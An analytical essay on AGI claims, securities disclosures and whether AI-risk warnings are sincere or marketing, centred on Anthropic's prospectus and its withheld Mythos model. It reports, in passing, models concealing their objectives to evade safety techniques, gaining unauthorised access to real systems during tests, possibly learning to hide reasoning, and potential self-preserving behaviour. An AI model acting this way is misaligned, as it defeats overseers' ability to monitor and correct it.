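*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to none. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. More reasoning effort made the standard runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves to finish a game.

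On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's 7.8%. Many news reports misleadingly compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup. Constantin, whose own publication ran that comparison, also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

The headline on that article gives the harness too much credit and the model too little. The adapter lets Astra remember its own reasoning, as a human player would, and contains no solutions to the games. In the standard setup, Astra is more like a player who forgets everything between turns except what is in a notebook. The standard setup is a sensible way to compare models from different companies, but the adapter probably gives a better idea of what Astra can do for customers. Better software can still raise scores a great deal. Franzen notes that in August Nvidia reported a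 score of 100% on the 25 games in the test's public set, using a system it had built.

The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and that standard. Astra closed most of the gap on these games, and on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. But a high score on such a test is much weaker evidence for AGI than a low score is against it, because the test covers only some of the skills a human can learn.

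The foundation's competition supports this reading. In December 2026, the Tufa Labs team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using an open-source entry that can run offline, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores are only roughly comparable because the contest and the Astra tests probably used somewhat different games. Still, the entry did about as well as Astra did in the standard setup, or better, which would be strange if a high score were enough for general intelligence.

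ARC Prize also has an incentive not to announce that AGI has arrived, because it raises donations to build tests that AI cannot yet pass and would have less to do after such an announcement. But it published its definition before Astra took the test, and it reported the 99.9% score alongside the lower one.

### Huang's claim and Marcus's objection

Huang claimed in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, the same month that the leading models scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone trying to build AGI, but it had no known agreement in which ownership depended on whether AGI had been achieved. Huang could therefore accept Fridman's billion-dollar-company test in conversation without consulting a partner or a panel.

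Gary Marcus, who has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, objects to definitions this generous. He thinks AGI must be flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. One successful business would not demonstrate those qualities, because an app can become popular for reasons that have little to do with its maker's intelligence.

He has made his position unusually easy to check. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet about what AI would be able to do by 2029, with five tests:

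- follow the plot and the characters' motives in a film
- answer questions reliably about a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would have lost the bet if AI passed three of the tests, but Musk did not take it. AI has since become very good at the tasks that involve text, code and proofs, so Marcus could well have lost years before the deadline. No robot can yet cook in an arbitrary kitchen. But even if AI had passed three tests, that would not vindicate Huang's remark, because the models of March 2026 were much weaker than those that followed within the year.

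### Did the order of events matter?

The contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI, since verified AGI would have ended its payments to Microsoft. Yet OpenAI never declared it while AGI had contractual consequences. The companies removed those consequences in April, and by September OpenAI's president was announcing the AGI era. A critic could infer from this timing that the clause had discouraged a declaration. That would be true only if OpenAI's fear of a dispute, or of rejection by the panel, outweighed the money it would have saved. It may have, but nobody outside the companies has shown it.

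Two other things also changed before September. Astra was far stronger than any model OpenAI had in April. OpenAI was also preparing for a share sale, which Reuters had reported in October 2025 could value the company at up to $1 trillion. The end of the clause, the new model or the share sale could each explain a declaration in September, so the date alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

For about four months around the summer of 2026, OpenAI had no AGI clause and strong commercial reasons to sound optimistic, yet Altman described GPT-5.6 as close to the AGI threshold but not past it. The end of the clause was therefore not enough by itself to make OpenAI declare AGI. Its executives seem to have waited for a model they could plausibly call AGI, which is some evidence that the technology affected what they said.

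The GDPval result, however, suggests that the standard of proof fell once nobody had the power to reject a claim of AGI. In December 2025, when the panel was still in place, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on most of the test's tasks. OpenAI could have used that result to argue that it had reached AGI under its charter, but it did not try. Its caution was reasonable, since GDPval uses single, well-defined tasks and a job involves much more. The same objection applies to the evidence for Astra, but it did not stop Brockman in September.

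Internal messages would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. The clause probably delayed Brockman's public statement if he was already telling colleagues in early 2026 that AGI had arrived, but probably didn't if he changed his mind when he saw Astra's results. Outsiders can say with more confidence that money shaped the definitions of AGI, because the companies wrote a profit figure into one of them.

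OpenAI also did not formally declare AGI, even though its contract with Microsoft no longer gave it any reason to avoid doing so. Brockman gave his personal belief and left users to decide. The share sale may help explain this. A company about to sell shares benefits when investors hear that AGI has arrived, but it also faces lawsuits if its official statements turn out to be false. Proving that an executive misstated his own belief is much harder than proving that an official statement was false.

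## Do companies tell investors the same as they tell the public?

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file an S-1 prospectus with the SEC that describes its business, finances and risks. Two AI developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, filed one in 2026. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's xAI in February. Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also made bold public predictions about AI that year, so anyone can compare those predictions with what their companies told investors.

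### What changes when words carry liability

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue, without proving that anyone lied, if the prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves out one that investors needed. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the document with reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the offering price. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, which makes the theoretical maximum about $81 billion.

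Essays and interviews are legally safer. A shareholder who sues over one normally has to prove that the speaker misled investors deliberately or recklessly. Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by Dogecoin investors over, among other remarks, Musk's statement that the cryptocurrency could become the currency of Earth. The judge called such remarks "aspirational and puffery". Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" would probably be hard to sue over for the same reason.

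A 1995 law protects listed companies when they make forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and product dates. A forecast is protected if the company labels it and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the law does not cover predictions in a first prospectus. Courts give those predictions weaker protection, under which a specific warning printed with a prediction can stop it from being misleading. The boldest claims in a prospectus often begin with "We believe", partly because courts also give opinions some protection. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides facts that undercut it.

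These rules encourage lawyers to list every risk they can think of, because an extra warning does almost no harm and a missing one could support a lawsuit. Lawyers also have to avoid describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Facebook's shareholders to sue over a warning that outsiders might misuse its data, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so.

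The law also restricts publicity before a share sale, to stop companies from stirring up demand with claims that are not in the prospectus. These restrictions still left Anthropic a lot of room to talk about AI. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in a few sentences, citing an SEC rule that limits such notices to basic facts. Three days later, two of its staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published a post on how fast the company's models were improving. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, and that AI might soon design and train its own successors.

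### The length of Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages (28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk sections of several technology companies and puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words, about the length of a novel, and Meta's at 15,600. Anthropic's section grew during drafting, from 80 pages in a version that Reuters saw in September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity*.

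The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how dangerous it thinks its product is. Quantinuum ranks second in Mills's comparison, with 50,400 words, and it makes quantum computers, which few people expect to threaten humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Many of Anthropic's are ordinary, such as losing key staff, losing one of the few customers that provide much of its revenue, or local opposition delaying its data centres.

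Other warnings have few precedents. Anthropic tells investors that its models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Anthropic also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The Facebook ruling explains this awkward phrase, because "may be circumvented" alone would describe a past event as a possibility.

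Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic tells investors much about the risks to them but says little about the risks to everyone else. That is true, but it is what the law requires. His complaint is about the law, and he argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

### Amodei's essays beside the prospectus

Amodei published at least four essays on AI in 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. The table compares his public statements with passages in the prospectus on the same subjects.

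| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if current trends last a year or two longer (June) | Abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures |
| AI that improves AI | It is starting to happen, including at Anthropic (September) | Claude models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" |
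| AI acting on its own | In 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet (September) | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Human extinction | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | "Concerns have been raised" that AI could pose existential risks |
| Medicine | AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years (September) | AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" |

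The passages from the prospectus cover the same subjects as the essays but contain no dates or probabilities for a reader to check. Readers of the essays could check in 2027 whether Amodei was right about the country of geniuses, which is roughly what other people call AGI.

On some subjects, Anthropic is no more cautious with investors than with the public. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it tells investors that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. The sentence begins with "We believe" and does not define "rapidly". Before the filing, newspapers reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion, over a quarter of the world economy.

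The public and investor accounts of recent progress are less consistent. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) shows that the company warns in its prospectus that it may notice a significant acceleration in its own development only after it has happened. Amodei stated as fact what the company described a month later as a possibility. However, he was writing about the whole industry, while the company was writing about itself. Anthropic also tells investors plainly that its models do a growing share of its research, which is the main basis for his claim.

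#### Closing the loop

The largest difference concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems with little human involvement. Amodei wrote in September that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In November he proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") is Anthropic's core business plan. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

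If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic raised money for something its chief executive wants the law to restrict. The company could do both without hypocrisy, just as a factory owner might keep an old chimney because cleaner ones cost money, yet campaign for a law that makes every factory replace theirs. "Closing the loop" might also stop short of the full self-improvement that Amodei wants to prevent. Still, people who read only the September essay would probably be surprised by how much the business depends on closing the loop.

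Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. On this point, the company told investors and the public the same thing. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to taking only one step by itself, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He wrote that limiting the pace of progress would require industry coordination and government support. By November, he was also describing some voluntary first steps towards the rules he had proposed.

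Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. A company in the lead has less to lose from a limit on pace that applies to everyone, and Amodei himself says an advantage of coordination is that developers would not sacrifice their commercial position. Musk and Sam Altman responded favourably even though their companies were behind.

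#### Extinction in the passive voice

Nolan reports the 10% to 25% estimate as Amodei's own. The corresponding sentence in the prospectus begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". It goes on to mention regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, and says that sufficiently advanced AI could endanger humanity if developers do not take appropriate precautions. Anthropic reports that some people have this concern without saying whether the company shares it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had tried to guess how lawyers would handle the subject. Its parody, which warned of "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation, is blunter than the real sentence.

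Amodei sounded calmer in November, when Anthropic sold its shares. He wrote in an essay that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is consistent with his estimate, because he may expect the industry to make some of the wrong choices. But someone who read only this essay might not guess that he had put the chance of catastrophe as high as one in four.

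The sale is an obvious explanation for the calmer tone, but Amodei had combined warnings with optimism long before it. In a January essay he wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, and he criticised "doomerism", but he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). His emphasis moved from danger in September to what people can do about it in November, while his stated position changed much less.

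### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Reporters and Mowshowitz disagree about how alarming the prospectus is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in history. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes the possibility of extinction very seriously, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most failures of alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) as ordinary problems. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Mills was comparing the document with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own staff say about AI.

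His point about the passive voice holds for extinction but not for every serious danger. Anthropic says directly that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that AI systems could develop "self-preserving behaviors". Investors who read these passages would be unlikely to mistake Anthropic's products for ordinary software.

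Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The mission appears on the first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The disclosure has a legal use as well as a promotional one, because shareholders who knew about this duty when they bought would find it harder to complain if the company gave up some profit for safety.

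According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic understates to investors how much it would give up for safety. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The difference looks like selective emphasis, since such sacrifices would appeal to the public but come at investors' expense.

### What a cautious prospectus can reveal

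A critic could argue that executives who leave their predictions out of a legal document do not believe them. But lawyers would tell a sincere executive to leave them out too. Suppose that 95% of companies with insincere forecasts would omit them from a prospectus, and 90% of companies with sincere ones would do the same. Someone who began with a 50% suspicion of insincerity should raise it to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

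after seeing that the forecasts were missing. The percentages are invented, but any realistic pair would be close together, because the law gives both kinds of company nearly the same reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic's warning to investors about the end of humanity is also weak evidence for the opposite view, that the company is sincere. Its defenders could argue that it would not give such a warning unless it meant it. But once Amodei had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, the lawyers could hardly leave the risk out, whether he was sincere or not. The warning may also have done little harm to the share price, which closed 17% above the offering price on the first day. Extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so the risk gives investors little reason to buy other shares instead. They have more to fear from a smaller disaster that leaves courts and regulators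 functioning.

Favourable facts in a prospectus are more informative, because a company that exaggerates them can be sued. Anthropic tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code. This is vaguer than the 80% in the June post, but the legal risk makes it good evidence that AI was already doing much of the company's technical work, though not evidence of when AGI will arrive.

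A company's spending is also evidence of what it expects from AI. Mills reports that Anthropic has committed to $750 billion of computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at that rate. Managers who expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts, so the commitments suggest that Anthropic's managers expect progress to continue. This evidence is imperfect, because the new shareholders would bear part of the loss, and Anthropic warns them that it could end up paying for equipment it doesn't need. A company could also expect enormous demand for AI without expecting AGI.

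### SpaceX and Elon Musk

Musk gives dates more freely than Amodei. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. He was then running xAI, which became part of SpaceX a few days later.

SpaceX is much more cautious about forecasts in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1. It tells investors not to give "undue weight" to its market estimates, which depend on assumptions and partly on management's beliefs. In a separate risk factor, it warns that its forecasts of market growth, and of its ability to capture those markets, may be inaccurate. Investors who took this advice would treat a confident date from Musk with some suspicion. But lawyers attach similar warnings to many kinds of market estimates, so the warnings are weak evidence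 of whether Musk believes what he said in Davos.

The prospectus also shows that a filing can include forecasts by people with a stake in them, despite the legal liability. SpaceX lists 41 outside sources for its market data. One is an article by the chief executive of Starcloud, a start-up that wants to build data centres in space, arguing that they can support the growth of AI. SpaceX sells the rocket launches that such a business needs. SpaceX states that it did not commission any of the sources, but an author can have a stake in a forecast that SpaceX did not pay for.

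Musk's plans for robots mostly fall under different legal rules. The Optimus humanoid belongs to Tesla, a separate company that has been publicly traded since 2010. The 1995 law can therefore protect his predictions about Optimus, including production targets, if Tesla meets the law's conditions, but it did not cover predictions in SpaceX's initial public offering. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit from Tesla shareholders who said Musk had misled them about self-driving cars, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans. Musk can therefore be much freer in giving a date for a Tesla robot than in giving one in SpaceX's prospectus, even if he is equally confident of both.

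A prospectus from OpenAI would be a sharper test than either of these, because Brockman has said that AGI is already here. OpenAI's lawyers would have to decide whether to repeat that to investors and, if so, which definition to use. Semafor reports that Cooley and Wachtell are working on the offering. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* presents Anthropic's wording as a precedent for other AI companies, and lawyers tend to copy language the SEC has already reviewed. If OpenAI adopts similar warnings, they will therefore be weaker evidence of its executives' beliefs than Anthropic's were of Amodei's.

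### What regulators punish

The SEC has mainly acted against false statements about the present. It uses the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024 it settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said that its algorithms learned from its clients' data when they did not. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people were still helping with the great majority of orders.

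The case against Nate's founder also concerned claims about the present. The GenesisAI case did involve a forecast, but it was a revenue projection with a figure and a date. None of these cases was about a claim that human-level AI was near.

In 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC charged him with fraud within two months, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. The tweet was about money that either was or was not available when he wrote it. Musk has also been announcing deadlines for self-driving cars for about a decade, and the ones he missed have not led to a similar penalty.

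The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers rather than investors, and it can act against a deceptive claim without proving that the company meant to deceive. It has already brought cases against small AI companies. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 in 2024 after the FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

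In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry concerns the products' safety and what the companies have told customers about it, so it may never cover their AGI predictions. But subpoenas can require companies to hand over internal messages, which could show whether executives told each other the same things they told the public.

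## Are warnings that AI is dangerous a form of advertising?

Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the possible end of humanity, and investors still bid up the shares on the first day of trading. Some critics think such warnings help companies sell. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, because a model that can break into a bank's computers can probably handle the bank's programming too. A warning may impress customers and investors who would ignore an ordinary boast.

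Warnings may also lead governments to write rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Suppose safety audits cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. If the rule drives the smaller company out of business, the larger one may gain more from reduced competition than it pays for audits. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, an outcome known as regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

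A company that warns about AI only for publicity would warn loudly and lobby against any law that might slow it down. If it wanted protection from competitors instead, it would support new laws and want them to cover small developers too.

### From critics to companies

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named a related problem "criti-hype" in 2021. He thought critics often accept a company's claims about its product and change only the verdict from good to bad. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects this with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta. Investors value Meta partly because they believe its technology is extremely good at making people buy things, so a critic who accuses the company of controlling minds is repeating its sales pitch.

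Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's argument to fears about AI and suggests that people spread them "when they're selling something". This is a more serious charge, since the critics Vinsel described helped sellers by accident. But a claim can be true even if it is made to sell a product. Vinsel's argument is a good reason to check what a product can do before worrying about its effects, and in 2026 outsiders had an unusual chance to check.

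### The model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Because attackers could have used this skill as well as defenders, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and promised up to $100 million of free use. Approved customers could reach it through Amazon's cloud the same day, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced.

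Anthropic's claim was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from Mythos as low and said its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. It mainly feared a period when attackers could exploit flaws faster than software makers could fix them.

Independent experts disagreed about the motive more than about the danger. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play", but also thought the people panicking about it were right about the problem. He suspected that OpenAI then announced an equally frightening model to get some of the attention.

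A critic within the effective altruism movement argued that Anthropic was heading towards a share sale and might have been building excitement about a model that was not ready for release. The critic also accused Wiblin of repeating the company's advertising. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) had told listeners that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the previous model. But Anthropic ran this test on a copy of Firefox without some of its defences, and Mythos nearly always relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed. When those two flaws were removed, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

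Wiblin thought that holding Mythos back was costing Anthropic a great deal. The company's annualised revenue had just grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and he guessed that a release would push it into the hundreds of billions. Later results make this guess look too high. In the third quarter, when the public could buy a model of the same class, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. Even if the new models deserve credit for the whole increase of $37 billion, a delay of 63 days cost the company about

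$37 billion × 63 ÷ 365 ≈ $6.4 billion

in sales. The real cost was probably lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power. When it released a public version in June, it planned to withdraw it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Anthropic could not have served all the customers it turned away in April.

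### What outside tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated company network that it estimates a person would need 20 hours to take over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack. The best-known sceptical result came from Aisle, which sells its own AI tool for finding flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* showed that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. A security tester compares this result with several others in the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

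| Tester or project | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model | Nobody was defending the network |
| Aisle | All 8 cheaper models recognised one of the flaws | Aisle showed them the relevant code, and 5 of the 6 models it retested also raised false alarms about the corrected version |
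| Semgrep, a code-scanning company | Other models, told only which file to search, found neither of two advertised flaws | The test covered only two flaws |
| ExploitBench | Mythos built the most severe type of attack for 16 to 18 of 41 browser flaws, against 1 or 2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Mythos cost much more to run |
| Firefox | Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April 2026 | The count doesn't show how many of them attackers could have used |
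| curl, a widely used data-transfer program | Mythos found one minor flaw | Other AI tools had already searched the code thoroughly |

Finding a flaw and turning it into an attack are different skills. Cheap models could help find flaws once somebody had shown them where to look, but Mythos was far better at building attacks. Anthropic was therefore right that the model was unusually capable, but its lead was short. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, and AISI found that both models were well above the earlier trend in hacking ability.

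Some sceptics had interests too. When Schneier called Mythos marketing hype, he cited research by Aisle, a company that he apparently advises, according to the forum post. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had less reason to favour either side when he concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. He praised the quality of the reports but found them "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, so this is weak evidence about Mythos, but it shows that a tool can find real problems and still overstate their danger.

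### From withheld model to product

Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model, on June 9, eight days after announcing that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the model's guardrails block risky requests about hacking and biology and usually pass them to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had not considered any existing safeguards sufficient.

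In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls this routine "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. Amodei and Clark worked on GPT-2 before leaving to found Anthropic. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because OpenAI had only a general worry in 2019, while Anthropic could point to real flaws in software that people were using.

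Marcus also observes that no disaster followed. This doesn't show whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary, because software makers had spent those nine weeks fixing flaws and the public got a model with guardrails.

On June 12, US officials restricted foreign access to Fable on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut the model off. The company and dozens of security experts questioned the government's reasons, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). Anthropic argued that a newly discovered way around the guardrails gave attackers little they could not get from other public models. Schneier also played down the model, calling it "another incremental improvement", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026).

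In *Who pulls the plug*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic can't publicise its model as uniquely dangerous and then dismiss a hole in its guardrails as trivial. Both claims could be true if the hole let through only easy requests. Still, Anthropic emphasised the danger when it was choosing its own customers and minimised it when the government was blocking sales. Later versions of Fable returned to the market.

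### Which acts are hard to fake?

A company loses almost nothing by issuing a warning, so actions that require it to sacrifice something are better evidence that it is sincere. An action counts as this kind of evidence only if the company could foresee the sacrifice, and if a company that believed its warning would be much more likely to take that action than one that wanted publicity.

By this test, the nine-week delay is weak evidence. A company that believed its warning would very probably have delayed the release. But a company that wanted publicity might have done the same, since it was short of computing power and the delay brought it worldwide attention.

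Some of what Anthropic published about Mythos is more convincing. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave its training system access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of one kind of training episode, which may have taught the model to hide its reasoning. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left this out, because the error did not make Mythos look more powerful, it cast doubt on two earlier models that customers were already using, and outsiders would have found it very hard to discover.

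Political backlash is evidence of why a company gave a warning only if the company knew of that risk beforehand. In April, Anthropic could hardly have predicted that the government would restrict its next model, so the shutdown in June is weak evidence of why it gave its warning. But Amodei continued to warn the public after the shutdown. In September, with a share sale approaching, he wrote that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, although he knew by then that officials might respond by blocking a product. Someone who cared only about sales would have had good reason to wait.

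Anthropic's record on binding laws is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that its warnings are sincere. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. That may have been its real reason, but a company that issued general warnings for publicity would also be expected to oppose a specific bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and, before the governor vetoed the bill, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

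In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder Californian law, SB 53. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to hurt start-ups. But Anthropic already did much of what the law requires, so supporting it required little change. Belief that AI is dangerous doesn't have to lead to rules that favour large companies. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, concludes from the same events that AI needs a "public option". He wants funding for open-source models with publicly known origins and biases, and for open-source harnesses that balance capability and safety.

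Some warnings predate the companies. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". He had no product to advertise and was risking his reputation. Altman's early warning is weaker evidence against the advertising explanation. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By May he was suggesting to Musk that somebody other than Google should build it first, so the danger had become an argument for funding a new laboratory.

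Many of the companies' opponents give the same warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, want governments to ban the technology their warnings supposedly advertise. Hinton and Bengio have also warned about it. Digital Journal's *AI doomsday warnings unlikely to slow IPOs but questions linger* (2026) reports that an employee resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the industry was "gambling with our lives". These warnings make it hard to argue that companies invented the danger, but the sincerity of the people giving them doesn't show what executives believe. Outside warnings are also not always independent of the companies. Wiblin's alarm about Mythos came largely from Anthropic's own documents, much as Vinsel would have expected.

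The timing of warnings is weak evidence for the advertising account. Bordoloi (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta – Why are Companies Hyping Up Their Rogue AI?*, mocks three companies for announcing within weeks of each other that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. He connects the announcements with approaching share sales. But Meta had been publicly traded since 2012, so a first share sale can't explain its announcement, though a wish for attention could. Warnings about new models usually come at launch, but there is also an innocent reason for that, since developers have just finished testing them.

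Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is stronger evidence. In 2023 the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but it dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and requires it to publish regular risk reports. The company argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. By June it was calling for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" development across the industry, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

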